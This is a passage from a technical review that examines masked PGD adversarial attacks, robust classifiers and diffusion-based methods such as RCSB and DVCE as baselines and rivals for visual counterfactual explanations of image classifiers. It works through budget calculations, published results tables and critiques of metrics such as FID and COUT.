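When the attack can change only the first pixel, with a budget of 0.08 and a step size of 0.02, it needs four steps and ends at a score of +0.01. A mask can thus produce the sparse edit that Wachter and colleagues wanted, provided someone first chooses the right pixel.

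A mask can also make success impossible. Suppose only the third pixel is free, its original value is 0.8, and the score is still −0.15. The pixel can rise by at most 0.2, which adds only 0.10 to the score, so no budget flips the label. Failure at ε = 255/255, usually a warning sign of gradient masking, is therefore weaker evidence of it when the attack is restricted to a mask. The attack can only reach images that share the frozen pixels, and these may not include any from the target class.

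### How much larger the budget must be on a photograph

For a linear classifier, the masked attack produces the same shift as an unmasked attack of budget ε if its own budget is

$$\epsilon_M=\epsilon\cdot\frac{\sum_i|w_i|}{\sum_{i\in M}|w_i|}$$

A random 5% of the pixels has about 5% of the total absolute weight, so an attack restricted to those pixels needs about 20 times the budget to move the score by the same amount. In the earlier image-size calculation, a budget of 8/255 moved the score by 4.7, so the masked attack would need 160/255 to match it. If the mask instead has 30% of the total absolute weight, the attack needs about 3.3 times the budget, or about 27/255. A 5% mask has that much weight if its pixels average six times the weight of pixels in the whole image.

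The factor of 20 is too optimistic for a real photograph, because colour values cannot go below 0 or above 1. A value of $v$ can fall by $v$ or rise by $1-v$, so if the attack is equally likely to need a decrease or an increase, the average possible change is one half for any image. Even with ε = 255/255, the random 5% mask then moves the score by only about 3.8. To reach 4.7, the mask would have to cover at least 6.3% of the image.

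The factor also depends on the norm. If all weights have the same absolute value, the 5% mask requires 20 times the l∞ budget and about 4.5 times the l2 budget, but the same sum of absolute changes.

Deep networks can be far more sensitive to a few pixels than this calculation suggests, as the one-pixel attack shows. Even so, with the same norm and budget, a perfect masked attack cannot flip more images than a perfect unmasked one, because the unmasked attack can reach every image the masked one can.

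### Counterfactuals confined to a region

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, argue that counterfactual methods should also keep their edits within a fixed mask. In their example, a classifier correctly identifies a bird as a jay, and an existing diffusion method edits the photograph until the prediction is "bulbul". The edit changes the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so a viewer cannot tell which change mattered. If the method may edit only the head, or only the body, far fewer changes could explain the new prediction.

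They define a region-constrained counterfactual by two conditions. The classifier must assign the edited image $x'$ to the target class, and the image must be unchanged outside the region:

$$(1-M)\odot x'=(1-M)\odot x$$

Every successful result of masked PGD satisfies both conditions. Restricting changes to the region therefore does not exclude adversarial noise by itself, and the method needs a generative model to do so.

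The RCSB method uses an image-to-image Schrödinger bridge, which is related to diffusion models and learns to turn one kind of image into another. Here, it learned to fill holes in photographs. An edit proceeds in the following steps.

1. RCSB mixes noise into the chosen region and leaves the rest of the photograph alone.
2. The bridge model predicts the finished picture.
3. The classifier evaluates this prediction, and backpropagation gives the gradient that would make the target class more likely.
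4. RCSB smooths the gradient with the update rule of the Adam optimiser, divides it by the size of the first gradient, and moves the noisy image in that direction.
5. The bridge model removes a little noise, and the cycle repeats, 100 times by default.

Evaluating the predicted picture instead of the noisy one lowered FID from 46.4 to 27.5 in a test on about 2,000 images. The smoothing, the division and a start from partly noised original content brought it down to 16.1. Sobieski and colleagues also designed the updates so that the classifier influences the last steps least, partly to avoid adversarial changes.

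Their main tests use a ResNet-50 and three pairs of ImageNet classes, with about 2,000 images per pair. The table compares RCSB, with a region covering 10% of the image, with DVCE and the l2 version of ACE. DVCE is an earlier diffusion method that also uses the gradient of a robust classifier.

| Classes | Method | FID | sFID | S3 | COUT | FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, sorrel horse | ACE | 67.7 | 98.4 | 0.90 | −0.25 | 81.0% |
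| | DVCE | 33.1 | 43.9 | 0.62 | −0.21 | 57.8% |
| | RCSB | 8.0 | 16.2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 94.7% |
| Cheetah, cougar | ACE | 74.1 | 102.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 95.0% |
| | DVCE | 46.9 | 54.1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 99.0% |
| | RCSB | 17.2 | 26.6 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 100.0% |
| Egyptian cat, Persian cat | ACE | 107.3 | 160.4 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 97.0% |
| | DVCE | 46.6 | 59.2 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 98.5% |
| | RCSB | 23.0 | 40.0 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 100.0% |

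RCSB's lead over ACE on FID may be exaggerated. Sobieski and colleagues copied ACE's scores from *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*. The copied flip rates are all whole percentages, which would fit a test on only 100 images, and FID tends to be higher for smaller sets. The comparison with DVCE is more reliable because they ran DVCE themselves. RCSB's FID is still less than half of DVCE's on two of the three pairs and about half on the third.

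But RCSB copies roughly 90% of each photograph, while DVCE can change all of it. Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that the preserved pixels may skew scores such as FID. Enlarging the editable region from 20% to 30% of the image, with other settings unchanged, raised FID on the zebra task from 9.5 to 13.0 and the flip rate from 97.4% to 99.7%. So some of the improvement over unmasked methods comes from the mask rather than the bridge model, and a masked attack would benefit in the same way.

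### Choosing the mask

Researchers can take the mask for a PGD baseline from an attribution map, an object detector, a region drawn without regard to the classifier, or the pixels that the counterfactual method changed. Sobieski and colleagues tried the first three with RCSB, and their results show how much the choice affects the scores.

An attribution map scores each pixel by its contribution to the prediction. By default, RCSB computes this map with integrated gradients, which adds up the classifier's gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Keeping the 5% of pixels with the highest scores produced a scattered mask, so Sobieski and colleagues divided the image into square cells, summed the absolute values of the scores in each cell and kept the cells with the highest totals. In a photograph of a squirrel, cells of 16 by 16 pixels produced a mask that covered only the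 head.

Such a mask usually favours PGD because it tends to include sensitive pixels, but it can miss some. On a linear classifier, integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's weight by the difference between its value and that of the same pixel in the blank image. If the blank image is black, a black pixel gets a score of zero, even though brightening it might help PGD a lot.

Plain gradients (saliency) are closer to what PGD uses in its first step. Sobieski and colleagues tested RCSB with eleven attribution methods on the zebra task. Saliency gave the highest flip rate (98.4%) and the highest COUT (0.75), but also the worst FID (15.2). Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the prediction changes, gave the lowest flip rate (86.0%). Two baselines that both use an attribution mask may therefore perform quite differently.

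Object masks do not depend on the classifier. Sobieski and colleagues obtained them from LangSAM, a system that outlines whatever a text prompt names, such as "zebra". These masks can be used to test whether changing only the animal can alter the prediction. They are often large, which makes the attack easier, and Sobieski and colleagues discarded images in which the mask covered more than 40% of the area. Anyone running a PGD baseline would have to discard the same images.

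Free-form regions are irregular brush strokes, which Sobieski and colleagues assigned to photographs at random to simulate regions drawn by users. They also tested regions that avoid influential pixels, setting all but the lowest attribution values to zero before choosing the cells. The following results are for the zebra task.

| Region | FID | COUT | FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map, 10% of the image | 8.0 | 0.74 | 94.7% |
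| Attribution map, 30% | 13.0 | 0.70 | 99.7% |
| Object mask, up to 40% | 32.8 | 0.74 | 98.9% |
| Free-form, 10–20% | 6.7 | 0.85 | 87.6% |
| Free-form, 20–30% | 7.8 | 0.53 | 92.2% |
| Chosen from the 40% of pixels with the lowest attribution, 10% | 3.7 | 0.38 | 77.7% |

The COUT of 0.85 for the smaller free-form regions is hard to explain, since the two sizes give almost equal values on the other class pairs. The regions with the least influence on the classifier have the best FID and the lowest flip rates. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that RCSB leaves much of a free-form region unchanged, which improves FID. A PGD baseline with a random mask would probably have a better FID for the same reason, if its budget were small.

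The remaining option is to attack the pixels that the counterfactual method changed. ACE already computes such a region in its second stage, from the difference between the edit and the original. Many methods pass the photograph through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, which changes almost every pixel slightly. For these methods, the edit should be compared with the unedited reconstruction, because a comparison with the original would give a mask that covers nearly the whole image. *Counter-DECEIVR* includes a similar control, in which the model reconstructs the face without guided steps. None of these reconstructions changed the detector's decision, so the guided edits, not the re-encoding, caused the changes in its decisions.

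If a counterfactual method was allowed to change only a fixed region, the fairest mask for PGD is that region. Otherwise, it is the region the method changed. PGD then benefits from the method's choice of location, so the comparison tests only what the method put there. Because the mask may not exist until the counterfactual method has run, PGD serves as a control rather than a rival method. To test the choice of location as well, researchers can also report PGD results for two other masks of equal area, one from an attribution method and one chosen at random.

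Choosing a mask for the PGD baseline takes more care when the method being compared updates its own mask at every step. *MaskDiME*, for example, updates its mask from the classifier's gradients as it edits. If earlier changes remain in the image after the mask has moved, the last mask is smaller than the edited region, and a PGD baseline that used it would be at a disadvantage. Computing the mask from the difference between the finished edit and the original avoids this problem.

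### Masked pixel edits of zebras and horses

Published scores for masked pixel attacks are rare, but Carlyn and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation*, report some that come close. Their own method edits the code of an autoencoder instead of the pixels. It works in two stages:

1. For at most 25 steps, or until the label flips, the method changes the code without a mask. It adds up the gradients from these steps to see which parts of the code matter most. Carlyn and colleagues call the result latent aggregated gradients (LAG).
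2. It blurs this map, sets low values to zero, and starts again with changes confined to the remaining area. It stops when the classifier predicts the target class, or after 500 steps.

An ablation study measured what each part contributes by repeating the edits on 100 random images of zebras and sorrel horses. Some runs removed the autoencoder and changed the pixels directly, and the mask also varied between runs. The masks labelled IG come from integrated gradients, and those labelled LIG come from the same technique applied to the autoencoder's latent code.

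| Edit | Mask | FID | sFID | S3 | COUT | FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | None | 82.7 | 103.4 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 99% |
| Pixels | IG | 26.8 | 68.9 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 95% |
| Code | None | 70.1 | 87.9 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 100% |
| Code | IG | 60.2 | 82.0 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 100% |
| Code | LIG | 48.8 | 80.5 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 98% |
| Code | LAG | 48.6 | 78.5 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 99% |

The pixel edits are similar to PGD but not identical. Carlyn and colleagues give Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 as the default for all their experiments and state no ε. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so its first step changes every colour value by almost exactly 0.01 according to the gradient's sign, as l∞ PGD would with that step size. Later steps also include momentum, and the method never projects the result back into a ball. On a scale from 0 to 1, 500 steps of about 0.01 are enough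 for any colour value to cross its whole range.

This freedom probably explains why the unmasked pixel edits score poorly. They have the worst FID in the table and an S3 of only 0.74, and Carlyn and colleagues describe considerable visible artefacts. Because the attack was unbounded, these results do not contradict the expectation that PGD with a small budget would score well.

#### Why the masked edit has the best FID

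Adding the mask lowers the FID of pixel edits from 82.7 to 26.8, by far the best value in the table. This is probably because most of each picture is now close to the original, so FID again compares many pixels with themselves. S3 rises to 0.97 for the same reason. The mask also gives the best sFID, since an untouched horse still matches other photographs of horses and zebras well.

None of this requires the edits to look right. Carlyn and colleagues report that the masked pixel edits still changed many background pixels, which is possible because their mask is soft and blurred. They also consider pixel edits semantically meaningless, but elsewhere they write that stripes appeared under almost all the strategies when they turned a horse into a zebra, so the pixel edits may have contained some hint of stripes among the artefacts.

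The code edits also include the autoencoder's reconstruction errors, which can affect the entire image with or without a mask. These errors may explain part of the gap between 26.8 and 48.6.

#### Why it has the worst COUT

The same mask lowers the COUT of pixel edits from 0.51 to 0.07. Failed edits can explain only a little of this drop. Even if the five images that did not flip all had the lowest possible score of −1, the other 95 would average only 0.13.

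Early stopping is a more likely cause, since an edit that ends just past the decision boundary tends to have a low COUT. All the edits follow the same stopping rule, but some can overshoot the boundary more than others. In the linear example above, a step of 0.01 on every pixel adds 1.5 to the score, while the same step on a mask with 30% of the weight adds 0.45. The unmasked edit can therefore end further past the boundary, with a more confident prediction. Carlyn and colleagues do not report the final probabilities, so this explanation is untested.

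The order of insertion may also matter, because Adam, like l∞ PGD, tends to change many pixels by similar amounts. An adversarial pattern may also work only when nearly all of it is present, while a few clear stripes could shift the prediction on their own.

Masked pixel edits score 0.07 on COUT and LAG edits score 0.81, but the two differ in both the kind of edit and the mask, so the gap doesn't by itself show that COUT recognises explanations. With an IG mask for both, the scores are 0.07 and 0.53, so the kind of edit accounts for 0.46 of the difference and the better mask for the remaining 0.28. Carlyn and colleagues found that the IG mask failed to localise code edits, so it was a weak mask for them. Without a mask, COUT barely separates pixel edits, at 0.51, from code edits, at 0.56.

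The table has no row for pixel edits with a LAG mask. Enlarging the mask to the size of the photograph would make that row possible and would bring the comparison closer to the fair one described above. Until then, the flip rates are of little use, since 95% and 99% differ by only four images.

Carlyn and colleagues' method outperformed unmasked diffusion methods, and they infer that masking alone can improve counterfactuals, without a generative model. Their pixel results support this only for FID, sFID and S3. With the mask, COUT and the flip rate fell, and the artefacts remained.

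### Masks in other counterfactual methods

Masks also improved FID in experiments with other kinds of edits. *CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) edits one learned concept at a time and sets the gradient to zero outside the area where that concept is likely. To add a cockscomb to a hen, for example, the method should change only the area near the head. Masking lowered FID further but slightly reduced the number of flips.

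*MedDiME* (2026) tests masks on photographs of skin lesions using a classifier that detects whether the picture includes a ruler. A fixed mask improved FID and the pixel distance because it reduced the size of the edits. A mask that followed the classifier's gradients from step to step gave the best results overall.

A mask's effect on COUT is less predictable. Removing the mask from *Counter-DECEIVR* lowered its COUT to 0.617 and raised its FID to 21.249, but adding a mask in the *FiRe* experiments improved FID and lowered COUT. Carlyn and colleagues found that a mask lowered COUT for pixel edits, while a LAG mask raised it for code edits. A mask can raise COUT by concentrating the edit on influential pixels, or lower it by leaving the final prediction less confident.

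A masked method's lower FID than unmasked methods is therefore weak evidence for its generative model. Sobieski and colleagues provide better evidence by giving the same kind of mask and guidance to three other diffusion-based inpainting methods. On the zebra task, these had FIDs of 42.5, 43.2 and 63.8, far worse than RCSB's, although each flipped at least 96% of the labels. The two slower methods processed only about 800 and 400 images in the time available, which probably raised their FIDs. But the one with an FID of 42.5 processed about 2,000, so the bridge model itself improves realism.

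### Adding masked PGD to the RCSB tests

Masked PGD would extend that experiment to an edit made without a generative model. Neither the 2024 preprint of the RCSB paper nor the 2025 conference version has a PGD row in its tables. Adding one would take little compute. RCSB evaluates the classifier's gradient 100 times per image, so PGD could take 100 steps in the same region without needing the compute-heavy bridge model.

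Setting PGD's budget is harder because RCSB has no ε to match. RCSB can replace a black stripe with brown fur, which changes some colour values by a large part of their range. Giving PGD the same freedom, with ε = 255/255, would let it fill the region with strong noise, which could make any counterfactual method look good by comparison. The smallest successful ε and a budget matched to the l2 distance of RCSB's edit would be more informative, if both attacks run until they reach RCSB's target probability.

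Masked PGD could also test the main argument for fixed regions. Sobieski and colleagues write that if an edit to the jay's head changes the prediction, one can be certain that the new prediction is based on the changed head. This is true in the sense that nothing else in the picture changed. But masked PGD might flip the same label with invisible noise on the head, or even on the copyright caption, and we would learn nothing about beaks or feathers from that.

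When restricted to regions chosen from the pixels with the lowest attribution, RCSB still flipped the labels of 77.7% of the zebra and horse images and more than 90% of the images in the other two class pairs. These regions were not entirely irrelevant, since the chosen cells can include some influential pixels. Still, the results suggest that flipping a label by changing a region is weak evidence that the classifier relied on that region for its original prediction.

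A simple control is to attack the head and an equally large piece of background in the same photograph, then compare the smallest ε that changes the classifier's prediction in each case. If the background needs a much larger ε, the classifier is more sensitive to the head. If the two values are similar, changing the prediction by editing the head is unremarkable, and the explanation depends entirely on what the edit shows there.

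Sobieski and colleagues also recognise that changing the prediction by editing a bird's head does not prove that the head alone determines the predicted species, because a red eye might change the prediction only in combination with feathers already in the photograph. They warn that a visually appealing region can make users overconfident.

They also asked 15 people with a background in machine learning to compare RCSB's edits with unmasked edits by DVCE. Thirteen found the RCSB edits more useful for understanding the classifier, mostly because the changes were more localised, easier to interpret and closer to human intuition. The examples came from the paper's figures, which may not be typical. Since only the RCSB edits were masked, the study cannot show whether participants preferred them for being local or for being meaningful. Showing participants masked PGD edits of the same regions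 would help distinguish the two.

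## Robust classifiers, where the attack itself produces visible changes

PGD noise fools an ordinary classifier because the classifier reacts to faint patterns that people cannot see. A robust classifier largely ignores such patterns, so an attack has to make a larger change, which people can often interpret. If an attack on a photograph of a cougar makes the animal look like a cheetah, the true label has changed too, and by Freiesleben's definition the image is no longer an adversarial example.

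### Adversarial training

The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which trains it on attacked images. It solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $y$ for the correct label. The inner maximisation is an untargeted attack and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. In practice the two alternate. PGD first perturbs a batch of training images to raise the loss, with the weights fixed, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

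Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in this way, with an l2 budget of 3 and seven PGD steps of length 0.5. Each weight update needed eight gradient computations instead of one. For "restricted ImageNet", which groups some of the classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird", their table lists a budget of 3.5 but seven steps of only 0.1. Starting from the training image, those steps can move at most 0.7, so either the table contains an error or the training attack was much weaker than its budget allowed.

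A linear example suggests why adversarial training favours visible features. Suppose a classifier must tell zebras from horses. Stripes shift some pixels by 0.3 towards "zebra", while thousands of other pixels carry a cue of only 0.01, perhaps from differences in lighting. Ordinary training uses both, because thousands of weak cues add up. An attacker with an l∞ budget of 8/255, or 0.031, can turn a cue of 0.01 into −0.021, which points to the wrong class, but can only reduce the stripe cue to 0.269. Under attack, the classifier does better to ignore the weak pixels and rely on the stripes. The gradient of a linear classifier's score with respect to the image is its list of weights, so PGD would then change the stripes the classifier relies on.

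### Perceptually aligned gradients

Researchers call a gradient perceptually aligned if it follows features that people associate with the class. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that reconstruct faces from face classifiers. On adversarially trained models, the gradients trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that, conversely, training a model to have aligned gradients can make it more robust.

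*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) offers an explanation based on the data distribution. Adversarial examples usually lie near or beyond the edge of the training data, where real images are rare. Adversarial training seems to move them back towards regions with many real images.

Similarity scores from robust networks also agree more closely with human judgements. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on BAPPS. This dataset records which of two altered images people think looks closer to an original. For the smallest model size, ViT-B/32, the mean score is 69.1 for ordinary CLIP and 74.1 for the robust versions.

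However, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) found very little alignment by a stricter measure. It compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in a model's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of images that the model confidently assigns to a class. Even for the most robust models, the overlap was only slightly above chance. This result need not contradict the face gradients, because a robust classifier can respond sensibly near a photograph and still confidently classify countless unrecognizable images. It is still a reason to limit how far PGD may move from the factual image.

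### Santurkar and colleagues: one classifier as an image editor

Santurkar and colleagues ran targeted PGD on one robust ResNet-50 per data set, without a generative model. They turned horses into zebras, apples into oranges and summer scenes into winter ones. They also generated images from scratch, starting with a blurry seed sampled from a normal distribution fitted to the target class. All the attacks in the following table use the l2 norm. The last column is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

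| Task | ε | Steps | Step length | Greatest distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the class, restricted ImageNet | 300 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Horse to zebra and similar, full ImageNet classifier | 60 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Horse to zebra and similar, two-class classifiers | 60 | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Generation, ImageNet | 40 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Generation, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |

The budget of 60 has no effect on the two-class classifiers, because the steps cannot move the image more than 40 from the original. The budget of 300 is hardly a limit either, because if the colour values of a 224 by 224 photograph are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the most distant possible image is about 296 away.

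These budgets are also far larger than those used in training. The two-class classifiers were trained to resist perturbations of length 5, and the edits may be eight times as long. An l2 budget of 3, spread evenly over a photograph, changes each colour value by about 2/255, which is too little to notice whichever classifier is attacked. Visible edits therefore require a large budget as well as a robust classifier. With a small budget, a PGD baseline would often fail to flip a robust classifier's label.

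When Santurkar and colleagues trained a horse and zebra classifier to resist l∞ attacks instead of l2 ones, it seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and the edits from zebra to horse did not look plausible. They count this as a failed image translation, but it would be a successful explanation because it reveals a shortcut that a developer would want to know about.

On ImageNet, the generated images, which are raw PGD output, scored higher than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on the Inception score (259.0 to 233.1), which rewards images that a classifier labels confidently. Their FID was much worse (36.0 to 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception score to the images being essentially adversarial examples, which also tend to raise the confidence of other networks. A score that relies on a second classifier can therefore overrate PGD even when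 the edits are visible.

### Boreiko and colleagues: sparse changes in the l1.5 norm

*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) defines a visual counterfactual as the image within a fixed budget that gives the target class the highest probability. On an ordinary model, this produced only high-frequency noise. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, keep this definition but change the norm, because l2 edits of robust ImageNet classifiers altered the whole picture. The l1 norm went too far the other way and gave single pixels unnatural colours. As a compromise they chose the l1.5 norm,

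$$\|\delta\|_{1.5}=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^{1.5}\Big)^{2/3}$$

In the three-pixel example, the shortest l2 change that reaches the border moves the pixels in proportion to their weights. The shortest l1.5 change moves them in proportion to the squared weights, by 0.066, −0.016 and 0.004, so the most influential pixel accounts for a larger share of the change.

Plain PGD needs a projection after each step, and there is no efficient one for the l1.5 norm. Boreiko and colleagues therefore use a Frank-Wolfe method, which never leaves the allowed set:

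1. The method computes the gradient of the target class's log-probability at the current image $x^k$.
2. It finds the image $s^k$ that would be best if the classifier were linear, among all valid images within the budget.
3. It moves part of the way there, to $x^{k+1}=(1-\gamma^k)x^k+\gamma^k s^k$. Both images satisfy the limits, so any mixture of them does too.
4. The fraction $\gamma^k=M/(2+\sqrt{k})$ shrinks over time. $M$ starts at 2 and falls by a quarter whenever progress stalls, by the same rules that AutoPGD uses to halve its step size.

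They call this Auto-Frank-Wolfe and run it for 75 iterations from each of five random starts, keeping the image with the highest target probability. For the l2 norm, where AutoPGD is available, the two optimisers reached similar probabilities, so the norm probably matters more than the optimiser.

The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained against l2 attacks and then fine-tuned to resist attacks in several norms. Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged edits for 94 target images, and could tick any of three properties for each edit. The table shows their answers, the other results, and the average change each budget allows on a 224 by 224 image.

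| | l1, ε = 400 | l1.5, ε = 50 | l2, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change per value, spread over the whole image | 0.7/255 | 4.5/255 | 7.9/255 |
| Change per value, spread over 5% of the image | 14/255 | 33/255 | 35/255 |
| FID | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Overlap of the changes with the object (0 to 1) | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| "Realistic" | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| "Meaningful features" of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
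| "Subtle, yet understandable" | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The l1.5 and l2 budgets allow similar changes in a small region, but the l2 budget allows almost twice as much change across the whole image. This is consistent with the extra background changes in the l2 edits. Participants found the l1.5 edits more realistic and more subtle than the l2 edits, but not more meaningful. The reported p-values of 0.02 for realism and 0.00005 for subtlety are probably too low, because they seem to have been calculated as if every rating were independent, although each person rated many images.

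A rating of 63% for meaningful features is remarkably high for an attack. But participants called fewer than 40% of the edits realistic, and the study did not include an ordinary classifier.

Edits aimed at the class "granny smith", a kind of apple, kept showing something like text. Boreiko and colleagues checked the 1,300 training photographs of that class and found watermarks in 90, 53 of them from the photo agency iStockphoto. When they added the iStockphoto watermark to test images, the share of "granny smith" predictions that were correct fell from 61.1% to 43.8% on the robust classifier and from 90.3% to 53.2% on an ordinary ResNet-50. These percentages fit a test set with 30 photographs of the class and a rise in false "granny smith" predictions from 14 to 27 on the robust classifier and from 3 to 22 on the ResNet-50. The counts are small, but they show that an attack on a robust classifier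 can point to a fault that ordinary classifiers share.

### Augustin and colleagues: borrowing a robust gradient

The fine-tuned ResNet-50 classified only 57.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary version, so most people want explanations of classifiers that are not robust. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues first guided a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier's gradient. The resulting edits were tiny and resembled adversarial examples, even when the classifier was given only denoised images. Their method, DVCE, therefore also uses the gradient of a robust classifier.

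Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier to be explained, $w$ that of the robust one, and α an angle, fixed at 30°. If $w$ is within 30° of $v$, the method uses $w$ as it is. Otherwise it projects $w$ onto the cone of directions within 30° of $v$:

$$g=\langle u,w\rangle\,u,\qquad u=\cos(\alpha)\frac{v}{\|v\|}+\sin(\alpha)\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. DVCE scales the result to a fixed length and combines it with a pull towards the factual image, measured in the l1 norm. The combined direction shifts each denoising step. The process starts halfway through a 200-step noise schedule, so that the edit keeps the overall structure of the photograph.

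#### The user study

Augustin and colleagues asked 20 volunteers from machine learning and related fields to rate 44 counterfactuals. None of the volunteers worked on visual counterfactuals or had seen the images before. For each counterfactual, they saw the original photograph and, in random order, edits by DVCE, the l1.5 attack and Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method adapted to generate counterfactuals. They could again choose any of three properties.

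| | DVCE | l1.5 attack | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful features of the target class | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Subtle, yet understandable | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

This is close to a human comparison between an attack and a diffusion method. DVCE, the diffusion method, leads by 13.6 percentage points on meaning, and the attack leads by 5.6 on subtlety. But the attack used a radius of 150, three times that of the earlier study, which probably made its images somewhat less realistic.

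The results for Blended Diffusion show why participants should be asked about realism separately from meaningfulness. When it should have changed a siamang into a gorilla, it left the photograph unchanged, and 80% of participants called the result realistic but only 20% found it meaningful.

All three methods explained the robust ResNet-50 in this study, so DVCE did not need the cone projection. The ratings therefore do not cover edits made with another model's gradient, which are the paper's main contribution.

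Augustin and colleagues also devised a version of FID that penalises leaving images unchanged. They divided the classes into two groups, edited images from each group into classes of the other, and compared the edited images with training images from the target group. Unedited photographs score 41.5, the l1.5 attack 25.6 and DVCE 17.6. An invisible PGD perturbation computed against an ordinary classifier should score near 41.5, so this test would be useful alongside the usual benchmark scores.

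### A competitor on one classifier, a control on the other

PGD is a control for the scores on an ordinary classifier, but it becomes a competing explanation method when the classifier is robust. It needs no diffusion model, and the classifier alone determines what the edit shows. A diffusion method then has to outperform PGD by enough to justify the extra computation and the influence of a second network.

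A score gap on one kind of classifier therefore does not carry over to the other. Boreiko and colleagues ran the same attacks on versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in training. They computed FID for edits of ordinary test photographs and for edits of images unlike the training data. In the second case, an almost unchanged image scores badly.

| Training | Accuracy | l1.5: test photographs | l1.5: unusual images | l2: test photographs | l2: unusual images |
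|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 9.4 | 50.3 | 20.0 | 60.3 |
| Robust, l∞ | 62.4% | 8.3 | 39.3 | 9.1 | 34.9 |
| Robust, l2 | 57.9% | 8.4 | 24.3 | 8.4 | 22.8 |
| Robust, l2 and then several norms | 57.5% | 6.9 | 22.6 | 7.9 | 23.1 |

Suppose a diffusion method had an FID of 25 on the unusual images for both the ordinary classifier and the robust classifier listed last in the table. On the ordinary classifier, this would be half the FID of the l1.5 attack, which suggests that the method's edits are more than noise. Its FID would be slightly worse than the attack's on the robust classifier, suggesting that the diffusion model adds no realism there.

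Published tables sometimes mix results from robust and ordinary classifiers. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* reports a flip rate of 83.8% for the l1.5 attack on a robust ResNet-50 and 84.0% for DVCE on an ordinary one. Because the classifiers differ, the similar rates are weak evidence of how the methods compare.

The quality of the edits also depends on the norm and radius used in robust training. The l∞ classifier in the table gives much worse results on unusual images than the l2 classifiers. On CIFAR-10, Boreiko and colleagues found that an l2 training radius of 0.1 was too small for convincing edits, while radii from 0.25 to 0.75 gave edits of similar quality and a radius of 1 brought back artefacts. The average FID of the l1.5 edits barely reflected these differences, at 31.6 for a radius of 0.1 and between 29.9 and 32.2 for the others.

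### Which classifier does a borrowed gradient explain?

DVCE produces visible edits for ordinary classifiers, but the visible changes may come from its auxiliary robust classifier. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* objects that DVCE's counterfactuals are "confounded by the auxiliary model". It adds that the robust classifier needs training data very similar to that of the classifier being explained, which may not be available.

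The objection is geometrically plausible. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the direction $u$ is 0.87 times the explained classifier's unit gradient plus 0.5 times the robust one's. The explained classifier's gradient has the larger weight but produced hardly any visible change on its own, so the visible changes could come mostly from the robust classifier's gradient.

Augustin and colleagues reply that the projected direction always raises the explained classifier's probability for the target class, but may not raise the robust classifier's. They chose 30° to stay close to the explained classifier's gradient. "Always" is slightly too strong, because the printed formula reverses the direction when the two gradients are more than 120° apart, though this is probably rare. More importantly, PGD noise also raises the target class probability, so a higher probability shows that the edit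 is valid but not where its visible features come from.

Their experiments are more informative, but the results are mixed. Replacing the robust classifier with either of two others changed the edits no more than a new random seed did. But all three had been fine-tuned to resist attacks in several norms, so they may have supplied similar features. At angles of 15° or less, the edits often showed no features of the target class, which suggests that the robust gradient provides much of the visible content. Väth and colleagues obtained recognisable edits for an untrained network, which also supports the objection.

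The watermark is the best evidence that the robust classifier does not dictate the content of the edits. DVCE edits towards "granny smith" showed text for the robust classifier, but not for Swin and ConvNeXt, two ordinary classifiers explained with the robust one's help. Augustin and colleagues suggest that training on a larger set of images made these two rely less on the watermark, but consider this unproven. Adding the watermark to test photographs, as in the earlier study, would show whether the two classifiers ignore it.

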